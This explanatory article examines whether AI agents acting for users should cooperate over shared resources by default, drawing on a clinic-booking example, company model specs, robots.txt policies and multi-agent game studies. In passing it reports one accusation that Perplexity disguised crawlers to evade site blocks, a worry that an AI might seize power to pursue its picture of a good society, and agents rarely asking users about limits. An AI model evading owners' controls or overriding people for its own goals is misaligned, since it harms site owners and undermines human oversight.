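# Cooperative defaults chosen by platforms for AI agents that act for users

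## What a cooperative default is and who sets it

A delegated agent is an AI system that acts on a person's behalf, whereas an ordinary chatbot only gives advice. That person is the agent's user, or its "principal" in law and economics. The platform is the company that supplies the agent and sets how it initially behaves. A default is a setting that applies until someone changes it. A cooperative default makes the agent share, hold back or follow the rules of a common resource, even when acting more selfishly would benefit its user. The user can switch this behaviour off through an opt-out.

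Such agents are already a consumer product. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's announcement of 2 December 2026, opened the company's personal agents, called dots, to Plus subscribers worldwide. A dot can notice that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* also lists scheduling meetings and making travel arrangements among the tasks. Most of these tasks affect someone other than the user. The shop that pays the refund is a counterparty, meaning a person, firm or agent that the user's agent deals with. A traveller who wanted the seat that the agent booked is a third party, meaning someone other than the agent's user who is affected by the action.

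As companies deploy more agents, the agents increasingly interact with each other on behalf of users whose interests only partly overlap. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* describes this as a shift from mostly cooperative to "mixed-motive" interactions. These can contain social dilemmas, such as the prisoner's dilemma and the tragedy of the commons, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. A party cooperates when it takes the action that is better for the group, and defects when it takes the one that is better for itself at the group's expense.

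### Four users and one clinic

Suppose four people each ask their agent for an appointment at the same clinic, where slots are scarce. Every agent books one slot. Each agent can also hold a second slot in case its user's plans change, and release it later. Each user's result starts at 0. An extra hold adds 2 to its user's result and subtracts 1 from the result of each of the other three users, because those users find fewer free slots and wait longer.

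| Other agents placing an extra hold | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result if the user's own agent also places one | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Result if it does not | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The upper row is better by 2 in every column, so an agent that considers only its own user's payoff places the hold whatever it expects the other agents to do. Each hold gives one user 2 and takes a total of 3 from the others. If all four agents place a hold, each user therefore ends at 2 − 3 = −1, compared with 0 if none does.

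The dilemma depends on those numbers. If the extra hold were worth 4, four holds would leave each user at 4 − 3 = +1, and an agent that held back would make the group worse off. Restraint is cooperative only when other people gain more from it than the user loses, so a company that ships a restrained agent is relying on an estimate of both amounts.

Suppose the platform ships the agent with the setting "one hold at a time". This is a commons rule, a rule that limits what each party takes from a shared resource. Other examples are a queue and a limit on how often a program may fetch pages from a website. The four users have typed something like "find me an appointment this week" and have not thought about holds. If all of them use this agent and leave the setting alone, each ends at 0. If the default were "place extra holds when useful", each would end at −1. A single user can choose only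 between the two rows of the table, but a company that supplies all four agents can choose whether everyone places extra holds or no one does. A company that supplies only one of the four can also choose only a row, and its cap leaves its own customer worse off by 2.

Some users would gladly accept the cap if the others did too. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), a game-theoretic model of people choosing between AI agents, calls such people conditional cooperators. They get an added benefit from mutual cooperation, and they cooperate when they believe the other side is likely enough to do the same.

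More obedient or more capable agents would not solve the four users' problem. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study people who delegate decisions to machines that then interact. They separate control problems, where an agent fails to act as its user would want, from cooperation problems, where agents serve their users faithfully but do badly together. They prove that the gap between what the users get and the best they could have had can be arbitrarily large, even when every agent shares its user's preferences exactly and always plays its best reply. In their proof, the bad outcome is also the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome that no agent can improve on by changing its own action alone. The four extra holds at the clinic are an equilibrium of this kind, reached by agents that each did their job.

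### Fixed rules, defaults and instructions

A clinic cannot tell from an agent's behavior why it holds only one appointment slot. The software may refuse a second hold no matter what the user types, which makes the cap a fixed rule. The platform may have set a cap that the user could lift but has not, which makes it a default. Or the user may have written "just one slot, leave the rest for other people", in which case the agent is following an instruction.

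People who argue about cooperative agents often confuse fixed rules, user instructions and defaults, but the objections to one do not apply to the others. The company alone sets a fixed rule, and a user who dislikes it can only switch to another service. Users decide what instructions to give. Responsibility for a default is harder to assign, because the user could have changed it but may never have known it existed.

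OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on the company's rulebook for its models, distinguishes defaults from "hard rules", which neither users nor the developers who build on the model can override. Defaults are the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference, and an explicit instruction overrides them. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* distinguishes a "moral AI", which can only cooperate ({C}), from an unconstrained AI, which can cooperate or defect ({C, D}). An agent with a cooperative default is unconstrained in this sense, because it starts from C but can also choose D.

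Defaults also differ in how easily they can be overridden. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates defaults that only an explicit instruction can override from "guidelines", which context can override too. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. In the clinic example, suppose a user writes "I'm in a lot of pain, please get me seen". If the one-slot cap is a guideline, the agent may treat that as permission to hold three slots, but if only an explicit instruction can lift the cap, it stays in place until the user asks for more.

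A user's instructions can also persist. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) describes agents whose users write custom rules that change the default behaviour, including rules about when the agent must seek approval. A rule such as "never hold more than one slot" stays in force and works exactly like the platform's cap, except that the user chose it.

### The layers of control

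Often more than one company shapes an agent's defaults. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in 2023, names three parties who shape what an agent does: the model developer, who trains the underlying model; the system deployer, who builds a product on it; and the user. In the paper's example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI trained the model and ran the infrastructure. Another firm built the app, chose the standing instructions and supplied the email template for invitations. A customer opened a session and said what needed scheduling.

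*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, describes a "layered system". Anthropic sets the outer bounds. Operators, the businesses that deploy the model, can change its default behaviour within those bounds, and users can adjust it further within what the operator allows. An operator can also lock a setting, so that what Anthropic or the operator considers a default is a fixed rule for the user. Whether a user can change a default therefore has to be checked in the finished product, because the model developer's documents do not settle it. OpenAI makes the related point that its rulebook describes the model and not the whole product.

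A short piece of text at the middle layer can determine whether an agent cooperates. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), a test of agents in simulated social dilemmas, five copies of one model share a world in which apples grow only if someone does the cleaning. Cooperators and defectors receive the same system prompt (the standing text a model reads before any task) except for one short item on their role, in which the agent cares either about the whole group or only about its own score. A booking firm could add either version to its product in a minute, and its customers would normally never see it.

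The software around the model affects its behavior even without such a line. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave programming agents vague instructions and recorded whether they stopped to ask what the user meant. The same model asked in 31.8% of runs inside its maker's own software and in 10.5% inside OpenCode, a rival shell.

### Why leaving the matter open is also a setting

A company that writes nothing about sharing still sets a default, because its agent has to do something when the second slot comes up.

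The best evidence on what agents do in that position comes from Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. They had five commercial models play a game in which six players, all copies of the same model, start with 40 units each and pay into a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool misses its target of 120, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining savings with a set probability. The basic prompt didn't include the players' objective. The revealing case is a probability of zero, where every unit paid in is a loss to the player and benefits nobody. They ran this case with the original wording, in which the group "must" reach the target, then with neutral wording, and then with an added statement that only the player's own final payoff mattered. The table gives the average amount each player paid in, out of 40.

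| Model | Original wording, no goal stated | Neutral wording, no goal stated | Neutral wording, only own payoff matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Four of the five models contributed heavily when nobody had asked them to, and for three of those four the added statement removed most of the giving. This looks like a habit of contributing an equal share, which Huynh and colleagues call a "default". It was not cooperation, since nobody was better off for it. The habit also differs between models, so a booking firm that swapped one supplier's model for another's could change how its agents treat other patients without editing its instructions. The evidence is thin in places (one game, ten runs per condition, a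 single phrasing of the goal), but a few such cases are enough to show that an agent can have a tendency even when the company specifies none.

Agents also don't reliably ask the user to decide. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on incompletely specified tasks, found that agents rarely asked for clarification when the missing information was a limit on what they were allowed to do. It advises users to state their limits before delegating. That is sensible for users who know which limits matter, but the four people at the clinic did not know.

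A default that nobody considered can also go unnoticed for a long time. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) examined posts by users of the agent OpenClaw, some of whom objected to how much it could access as soon as it was installed. One user distinguished defects in the software from a default that "shipped open". An agent that uses access it has had from the start is not malfunctioning, so the record of a run will not show a fault. The study recommends a narrow default that users can widen, though it has no evidence that a narrower one would have prevented an incident. It covers access rather than cooperation, but the record would also show no fault if an agent placed extra holds all day.

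### The two main views, and active choice

If a platform has to ship some default setting, the dispute is over which one. In the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes a range of options, and the serious positions lie between its two extremes. At one extreme, the AI is like a hammer, a pure extension of its owner's will. At the other, it has goals entirely its own and helps people when it is paid or feels like it.

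One view favours cooperation unless the user switches it off. In *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, published by their research group Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill (2026) argue that AI should go out of its way to help others, though they note that people have often said it should not. They propose drives that go beyond refusing to do harm and would benefit people other than the user, even if this made the AI slightly less helpful to the user. On this view, a clinic agent would ship with the cap on, and the user could lift it.

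The other view is that the agent should put its user first unless the user turns cooperation on. The agent pursues its user's interests and instructions, within the law and without lying, and lets the user decide whether to be generous. It takes the extra hold if the clinic permits one. OpenAI leans this way when it writes that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue on their own. Both views let the user make the final decision. They differ on what the agent should do when the user hasn't stated a preference, as was the case for every user at the clinic.

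Active choice is the alternative to both. The platform sets no default, and before the first booking the agent asks whether it should keep to one slot or place extra holds when they help. Shavit and colleagues suggest a similar opening question about the user's goals and preferences, but they expect the answers will almost always be incomplete. They also warn that asking too often makes an agent tiresome to use and can draw out sensitive information. Active choice therefore covers only the questions the company thought to ask, and the agent still falls back on a default when it meets a shared resource that nobody foresaw.

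## How today's agents treat other people when the user says nothing

When the user gives no instructions about a shared resource, an agent behaves as its developer trained it to. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long document on how their models should behave. The passages about people other than the user are general, so applying them to a case like the clinic takes some interpretation.

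### Acting for one person and considering the rest

Askell and colleagues divide those a Claude model deals with into principals and non-principals. The principals are Anthropic, the operator and the user. The model acts on their behalf and should give weight to their instructions. Everyone else is a non-principal, whose interests the model should weigh but for whom it doesn't work. In one example, a Claude model negotiates for one person against an AI agent, possibly another copy of Claude, that represents someone else. The model should be honest and considerate toward the other side, but "without representing their interests in the negotiation".

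The guidance is fairly clear for a two-sided sale. Suppose the agent is selling its user's bicycle. On a natural reading, it may not invent a rival bidder, because that would be a lie, but it doesn't have to reveal that the user would accept $50 less or steer toward a price that splits the gain evenly.

At the clinic, each agent takes slots without negotiating, and the people who lose out are not part of the conversation. Claude's constitution (Askell et al.) ranks being "broadly ethical", which includes avoiding inappropriately harmful actions, above being helpful. Harm to outsiders can therefore outweigh a benefit to the user even when the user has said nothing. But Claude applies this ranking using overall judgment. A slightly longer wait for three strangers is a mild harm, and Anthropic also treats unhelpfulness as a real drawback, so a Claude model could probably take the second slot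 or leave it without violating the constitution.

This looseness is deliberate. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to fixed rules because rules fail in situations that nobody foresaw, though they accept that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate. The loss of predictability matters more than usual with shared resources, because conditional cooperators hold back only if they expect others to do the same. They can predict what an agent will do much more easily if it follows a rule such as "one hold per patient" than if it weighs each case afresh.

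The document does contain a little reciprocity. A Claude model should be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return, and it may treat an agent with suspicion once that agent acts in bad faith. These rules don't specify how much of a shared resource the model should take.

Businesses and users can change these defaults, but Claude should apply more caution to an instruction that unlocks non-default behaviour than to one that makes it more conservative. If the default is to hold one slot, a request to hold more gets closer scrutiny than a request to hold fewer. That scrutiny may be light, because Claude should generally follow an operator's instruction when a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, with less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm rises. A booking firm's instruction to "hold a back-up slot for every customer" would pass easily, since customers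 do change their plans and one extra hold does little harm. The damage comes from thousands of such holds, and a model handling a single booking has no particular reason to add them up.

### A guess about what the user would want

OpenAI's Model Spec accounts for other people through the preferences it assumes users have. It describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". Under the October 2025 edition, the model should assume, unless it has evidence to the contrary, that users have "a weak preference" for kindness, truth, self-actualisation and "the general flourishing of humanity".

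OpenAI's assumption that the user cares about the other patients gives the agent a reason to consider them, but that reason disappears if the user shows otherwise. Anthropic's wording counts those patients' interests even if the user is indifferent to them. OpenAI adds that its assumption is only a default and must never override an instruction, even an implicit one. A patient who writes about being in severe pain has arguably given an implicit instruction.

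Under the Spec, the model should also consider third parties' plausible goals and preferences when interpreting an instruction, but it may not pursue goals that the instruction neither states nor logically implies. In OpenAI's example, a user has fallen out with a peer, and the assistant can suggest ways to approach the peer but must not message them on its own. It also may not pursue revenue for OpenAI or act as an enforcer of law or morality, so an agent could not refuse a user's request for a second slot in order to police the queue.

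A rule about side effects probably matters most for the clinic. Under this rule, the model should tailor its actions narrowly to the task and favour those that are easy to reverse and least disruptive "to the user, as well as non-users". Someone who asks for an appointment needs only one slot held, and holding a second affects other people without being part of the request. But an agent can release a slot in seconds, and a user unsure of their schedule that week might want a spare. The wording seems to favour holding one slot, and a user who wants two can ask for two. So a company that does not want its models to pursue the good of humanity may still have written something close to a cooperative default, largely to avoid bad surprises.

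In its March 2026 explanation, OpenAI defends keeping social benefit out of the model's goals. It says it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society. This is a serious objection to a model that overrules its user, but it is weaker when the user has said nothing, because there is no instruction to disobey and the company has to choose some behaviour anyway.

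OpenAI has since revised the Spec, most recently on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes concerning teenagers, false premises, outdated guidance and the model's account of its own limits, along with small edits, but none concerning third parties.

### robots.txt, a commons rule already in force

Website owners have set limits on automated visitors since long before AI agents existed. They can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which programs may fetch which pages. The convention is about three decades old and became a formal internet standard in 2022, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic clarifies what its three web crawlers do*. The file works only if the visiting program reads and follows it.

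About 13% of 668,523 sites sampled in September 2026 used robots.txt to set rules specifically for AI crawlers, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*.

A site's robots.txt file partly protects a shared resource, the server's capacity. Every automated visit uses some of it, and enough visits slow the site for everybody. Some owners instead use the file to keep their writing out of AI training or to keep a price-comparison service away. In those cases, an agent that obeys the file protects only the owner's interests, and whether this makes people better off overall depends on how much the owner gains and the user loses.

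AI companies distinguish between robots that crawl the web automatically and programs that fetch a page at a user's request. There is little dispute that the first kind should follow robots.txt. Google says its common crawlers, such as Googlebot, always respect the file on automatic crawls. OpenAI tells site owners to use it to manage GPTBot, which collects training material, and OAI-SearchBot, which serves its search features.

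Companies differ on whether robots.txt applies to visits that a user triggers. Google exempts a whole category of "user-triggered fetchers". Perplexity, an AI search service, does much the same, according to company documentation quoted in *Perplexity-User*, an entry in Can AI See It's catalogue of AI crawlers. Anthropic writes that its bots honour robots.txt and will not try to get around CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep programs out. According to Anthropic text quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Anthropic Updates Crawler Docs*, a site owner's control also covers Claude-User, the bot that fetches pages at a user's request.

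| Company | Program acting on a user's request | Position on robots.txt | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | Its rules "may not apply" | A user initiates the action |
| Google | Google-Agent and other user-triggered fetchers | They "generally ignore" it | A user requested the fetch |
| Perplexity, quoted by Can AI See It | Perplexity-User | It "generally ignores" it | A user requested the fetch |
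| Anthropic | Claude-User | Owners can block it | Separate robots give owners "transparency and choice" |

The programs in the table do different jobs. Google-Agent is the closest to a delegated agent because it navigates websites and acts for a user, while Claude-User retrieves content. Anthropic has a separate document for the browsers in which Claude completes tasks for people, so its promise about Claude-User doesn't necessarily apply when a Claude agent books an appointment.

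PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI's earlier documentation applied the robots.txt controls to all three of its agents, including ChatGPT-User, while the revised text named only the other two. OpenAI thus changed its stated policy on how ChatGPT treats other people's websites by editing a page for webmasters, and few ChatGPT users are likely to have noticed.

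Search Engine Journal explains the reasoning behind the exemption by comparing the software to an ordinary browser. When a person types an address into Chrome, it loads the page regardless of robots.txt, so by this reasoning software sent by a person should be free to do the same.

The comparison works well for one request that leads to one page, but less well for an agent told to find the cheapest flight. A person might compare six sites before losing patience, whereas an agent could open two hundred pages for every customer at once. How much of the server a visit uses does not depend on whether a user started it.

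However, strictly obeying bans can also harm people. Google's exempt category includes Read Aloud, which reads web pages aloud to people who request it. If that tool obeyed every ban, a site owner who wanted to keep AI companies out could also shut out someone who has trouble reading a screen. A speed limit would avoid much of this. Anthropic supports Crawl-delay, an instruction that lets a site ask a robot to wait between requests. An agent that respected such a delay but ignored outright bans would protect the server and still let its user read the page.

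For the user, the exemption is hardly a default, because the documentation from OpenAI and Google, written for website owners, describes no setting that lets a user make the agent comply. An owner who objects can still block the traffic by its network address. OpenAI and Google publish the addresses their fetchers use, and Temso's *Perplexity-User* notes that Perplexity does too. Blocking doesn't depend on the agent honoring a request, but the owner has to maintain the block.

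### How far a written policy predicts conduct

A published policy gives outsiders a standard for judging a model. Without one, a clinic that finds an agent holding five appointment slots can't tell whether the company intended it. OpenAI writes that a public target helps people tell a bug from a feature.

The policy is also some evidence of how the model will act, because companies train their models on it. Askell and colleagues write that the constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but concede that the behaviour might not always match its ideals. OpenAI gives specific reasons why its models depart from the Spec. Training can lag behind revisions, and the company usually writes the text for behaviour up to three months ahead. Training can also accidentally teach the wrong thing, and it never covers every situation. A model can also give the right outputs in training for unintended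 reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

The last two problems are the most worrying for shared resources, because training data probably includes far fewer contested waiting lists than requests for help with an essay. OpenAI has released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each, and it reports broad improvement over time. But even a good test of one model answering one user cannot show what six agents do to each other.

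A company's conduct can also differ from its stated policy for reasons unrelated to training. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues accuse Perplexity of disguising its crawlers when sites block them, though their employer, Cloudflare, has a commercial interest in the matter.

### What five models did when the stakes changed

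Huynh and colleagues had several agents play a collective-risk game together, and most models paid into a shared pool even when there was no catastrophe to avert. In the full study of 3,950 games, they tested whether payments varied with the size of the risk and the other players' behaviour.

The game shows what a model does when its instructions give the rules of a shared problem but no goal. None of the players had a user, so the results can't tell us whose interests a model puts first.

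Each of the six players can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of the ten rounds. If all of them contribute 2 every time, the pool meets its target of 120 exactly, and each player is certain to keep 20 of their 40 units. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 unless the catastrophe strikes, which is worth 40 × (1 − p) on average at a risk of p. That average is 36 at a 10% risk, 20 at 50% and 4 at 90%. A group that wants the highest average payoff should therefore contribute nothing when the risk is below 50%, and 2 units per player per round when it is above.

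None of the five models did this. Four of them contributed roughly 20 units per player at every risk above zero, and their average contributions below and above the halfway point differed by at most 0.2 units. The fifth, Grok 4.20, contributed far more than its share. Human groups in the original experiment reached the target in half their games at a 90% risk and in none at 10%.

The table shows results from games between six copies of one model, averaged over eleven risk levels from 0 to 100%. The best achievable average is 25.5 units per player.

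| Model | Games that reached the target | Average payoff per player | Main cause of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 20.0 | Paying when the risk was low |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 19.2 | Paying when the risk was low |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 18.9 | Paying when the risk was low |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 10.9 | Missing the target in the last round |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 5.0 | Paying after the pool was full |

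Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite groups met the target equally often, but Gemini's players kept four times as much, a difference a buyer would miss by comparing only success rates. Qwen3-235B's groups typically paid their shares for nine rounds and then nearly all stopped. Each of those groups would have succeeded if its members had repeated their previous payment.

Paying 20 units at a 10% risk can be reasonable for a very cautious player, who might prefer a certain 20 to a gamble that is worth 36 on average but could leave them with nothing. Caution cannot justify paying when the risk is zero. Even at 10%, an agent that pays out of caution may be more cautious than its user, because nobody has asked how much risk the user would accept.

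Adding the statement about the player's own payoff stopped most of the pointless giving at zero risk, but most of the models still didn't take the level of risk into account. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 19.8 units at a 10% risk and 20.2 at 90%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna changed substantially, from 7.7 to 20.1. So telling an agent to look after itself can stop it from giving out of habit without making it serve its owner well.

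In separate calls during some games, Huynh and colleagues asked the models whether a player would earn more on average by contributing 2 in every round and reaching the target or by contributing nothing and missing it. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk rose, but their contributions stayed almost the same. Asking an agent questions may therefore be an unreliable way to predict how it will treat a shared resource.

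### What they did when the other players changed

The models' payments depended more on how the other players behaved than on the risk. Huynh and colleagues placed one model beside five scripted players who always paid 0, always paid 2 or always paid 4. For the four models other than Grok 4.20, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in payments. The risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5%, compared with the half it would have explained for a player who always made the most profitable move. The study's title, *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, is a little too strong, because the models did adapt to their partners, though usually not in a way that maximised their payoff.

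When the partners never paid, the target was out of reach and every unit a model paid was wasted, yet every model paid something. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid 13.6 units before the target became impossible, and Claude Haiku 4.5 paid 7.7. Some of this may have been a reasonable way to learn what the others would do, since the models did not know that their partners followed a script. Payments made after the target became impossible are harder to justify. Three of the models stopped almost completely at that point, but Qwen3-235B paid another 12.1 units and Grok 4.20 another 11.1. The game did not display a running total, so arithmetic errors may explain some of the waste in games where the pool had already filled.

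Groups that mixed models failed in ways that could not have been predicted from any one model's record. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always met the target. When a copy of Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen tended to skip the last round and the others had contributed exactly their shares. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 could still succeed with a copy of Qwen because they tended to contribute slightly more than they needed to. A rule for sharing a common resource can fail in the same way if it leaves no margin. For example, if a clinic can see all its patients only when every agent keeps to one slot, a single agent from another supplier that takes two can leave a patient without an appointment.

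Most other models contributed less when they played with more copies of Grok 4.20, which was generous. GPT-5.6 Luna's contribution fell to 10.5 units, about half its usual share, when it played with five copies. Within any one game, a player who contributes less always does at least as well as one who contributes more, because the pool and the risk are the same for both.

Huynh and colleagues then simulated agents that tend to copy whichever other agent earns more. In a population of six, this favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that paid least relative to its partners. At a 90% risk, groups chosen by this process reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models picked at random. In a population of thirty, with groups drawn at random, the process favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, and this switch occurred in populations as small as seven or eight.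 By the same logic, a customer who compares agents at a single clinic would see the greedy one do best, while a comparison across many clinics could favour the one that takes its fair share. The simulation differs greatly from a real market, and its winners changed when copying depended only weakly on earnings or when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the competing models.

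## The case for shipping agents that cooperate unless told otherwise

When current models use shared resources, they follow habits that nobody designed for that purpose. People who favour a cooperative default want companies to choose those habits deliberately, and to choose ones that also help people other than the user.

Davidson and MacAskill make the fullest case in their Forethought essay of March 2026. They begin with a lorry driver who delays his journey to help at a crash, and a delivery driver who checks on an elderly resident whose post is uncollected. Both acts are admirable and go beyond the job. Davidson and MacAskill want AI systems to have similar tendencies, which they call "proactive prosocial drives". Most of their examples involve volunteering help or a warning, such as a city planner who raises a flood risk that nobody asked about. Holding back from a shared resource also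 fits the proposal, since one of the narrow drives they suggest is "favour cooperative options".

### Small benefits across very many interactions

Davidson and MacAskill's argument depends on repetition. In the clinic example, one agent that leaves the spare slot alone saves the group a net 1, which is almost nothing. But a company's agents share the same tendencies, so the saving recurs at every booking with similar numbers, and over a million such bookings it comes to a million. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, MacAskill pointed out that AIs already deal with millions of people every day, some of whom want political information, therapy or advice on how to act.

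Scale makes the choice of default important, but it doesn't show which default is right, because it multiplies mistakes too. Where the extra hold is worth 4 to its user, restraint leaves the group worse off by 1 each time. A company that misjudges a queue repeats for every customer an error that a person would make once.

Agents that hold appointment slots are a modest early example of the good such drives can do. Davidson and MacAskill concede that AI's limited autonomy constrains that good today. They expect the larger benefits later, and hope to see them in systems that run research organisations, shape political strategy or design institutions.

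### What users might want from everyone's agents

A company needs some basis for deciding which tendencies are good, and Davidson and MacAskill suggest users' collective preference. They imagine asking all users how models should behave in every situation, "not just when they are using the models".

A patient answering that question has to consider the times when other people's agents compete with hers. Her answer sets the behaviour of all four agents, so even if she cared only about herself, she would choose the cap, which leaves her at 0 instead of −1. Davidson and MacAskill think users would generally want models to encourage positive-sum actions, which leave people better off in total, over negative-sum ones.

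This is a thought experiment, and Davidson and MacAskill offer no survey to support it. It also works best when users are alike. A patient whose shifts change daily might gain 5 from a spare slot, so she would still end at 5 − 3 = +2 if everyone placed extra holds, and she would vote against the cap. Tony Senanayake, commenting on the Forethought essay, objects that collective preference can favour majorities at the expense of minorities, and asks whether governments should help set the boundaries. The imagined poll also leaves out people who have no agent, although they wait in the same queue.

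### Uncontroversial, open and low in priority

Davidson and MacAskill worry that a company could pass off its own values or interests as prosocial, for instance by steering public opinion on regulation, so they would limit an AI's prosocial drives to uncontroversial ones. For example, an AI should not look for chances to expand or restrict access to abortion, because many people would see either as harmful. They admit that much more could be said about where to draw the line. A cap on spare clinic slots would probably count as uncontroversial, but strict obedience to a website's ban on price-comparison bots might not, because the user and the site owner want opposite things.

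They also want companies to publish the drives and make them as easy as possible to verify. Models should answer honestly when users ask about their drives and, where appropriate, mention them unprompted. A patient could then find out why her agent holds only one slot without having read any company document.

The drives should generally rank below avoiding harm, staying steerable, and rules such as not deceiving people. Davidson and MacAskill's main reason is that an AI strongly committed to some picture of a good society might seize power to bring it about. For the same reason, they prefer context-specific virtues and simple rules to broad goals. In practice, this means a booking agent places a second hold when its user asks for one.

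A company could also put the drives in the system prompt instead of training them into the model. The agent would then cooperate only because it was instructed to, and the company could publish the instruction for anyone to read. Davidson and MacAskill expect prompted drives to be cruder than trained ones. As a compromise, they suggest training a model on many example prompts, so that it learns a sophisticated drive but acts on it only when instructed to. This is close to a cooperative setting that can be turned off.

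### Whether one company should go first

On 30 March 2026, Owen Cotton-Barratt asked in a comment on the Forethought essay what Davidson and MacAskill meant by "should". He was inclined to agree that prosocial AI would be more efficient for society, but found it much less obvious that a company should build it unilaterally. If buyers don't want prosocial drives, he argued, the company imposes its values on them and may push them towards another provider. He suggested changing the incentives instead, by shaping what consumers want, mandating prosocial AI by law, or taxing systems according to how prosocial they are.

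Davidson replied the next day that he had meant "should" from society's perspective. He agreed that the incentives are tricky when there are several companies, and that it could be a bad idea for one company to act alone.

This is a large concession, because the essay by Davidson and MacAskill also urges frontier companies to uphold a norm of prosocial AI "even against competitive pressures". The two positions are compatible if society establishes the norm before companies have to defend it, but that reading offers little guidance to a company that must decide alone what to ship next month. Forethought's companion essay, *AI character is a big deal*, treats competition as the core counterargument to the group's whole programme, because it may erase whatever character companies give their models today.

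The clinic example roughly shows when a company can ship the cap before its competitors do without leaving its own customers worse off. If it supplies one of the four agents, its customer loses 2. If it supplies two, each customer gives up 2 but avoids losing 1 to the other's extra hold, for a net loss of 1. With three agents its customers break even, and with all four they each gain 1. People who use other suppliers' agents benefit in every case. A dominant supplier, or a clinic that provides its own booking assistant, therefore has a much stronger reason to ship the cap than a small entrant does.

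### Why rules can leave a loss that concern for others removes

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that rules often cannot fully solve such problems if agents stay as selfish as their users like. In the clinic's case, those rules could be a ban on extra holds or a charge for them.

They use a single number, λ (lambda), to describe how much an agent cares about the group. The agent chooses the action that maximises

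V = u + λW

where u is its own payoff and W is the total of everyone's payoffs, including its own. An agent with λ = 0 is purely selfish. At the clinic, an extra hold raises u by 2 and lowers W by 1, so V changes by 2 − λ. The agent places the hold if λ is below 2 and leaves it if λ is above 2. Because W includes the user's own payoff, λ = 2 amounts to counting a stranger's loss at two thirds of the user's own. If the hold is worth 4, it raises W by 1, and even a very prosocial agent takes it. A fixed cap cannot make that distinction.

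A rule can depend only on what its enforcer can observe and verify. Huang and colleagues model this by sorting all possible situations into groups and requiring the rule to treat every situation in a group alike. In their example, two firms' agents build software together. A contract can forbid an agent from contributing nothing, but its enforcer cannot distinguish hard work from a token effort. Two selfish agents therefore make only a token effort, and both firms end up with less than if both agents had worked hard.

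The proof assumes that, under every available rule, there is some chance of a situation in which the best joint action is not an equilibrium for selfish agents. In that situation the agents settle on a worse one, and in all others they can at most match the best result. Huang and colleagues show that the average loss is therefore at least p × γ, where p is the probability of the least likely situation and γ is the smallest loss to the group from any joint action other than the best one.

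The argument depends mostly on the supposition, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Huang and colleagues therefore prove that the supposition holds under either of two conditions. The first is that a selfish act leaves the same evidence as a cooperative one. For example, a clinic may charge for second holds, but an agent that books the spare slot in a relative's name pays nothing. The second is that the maximum penalty is smaller than the gain from defecting, as when a maximum fee of 1 does not deter an agent whose user gains 2.

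Without such obstacles, selfish agents may be good enough. Suppose the clinic could see every extra hold and charge 3 for it, equal to the harm it does to other patients. The patient who gains 2 would not place a hold, but the patient who gains 4 still would. Huang and colleagues accept that their result fails where a contract can cover everything relevant, though they consider such settings unrealistic. The preprint of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* describes a loss that "no realistic mechanism" can eliminate. The abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, uses "no common mechanism" instead, which is easier to defend.

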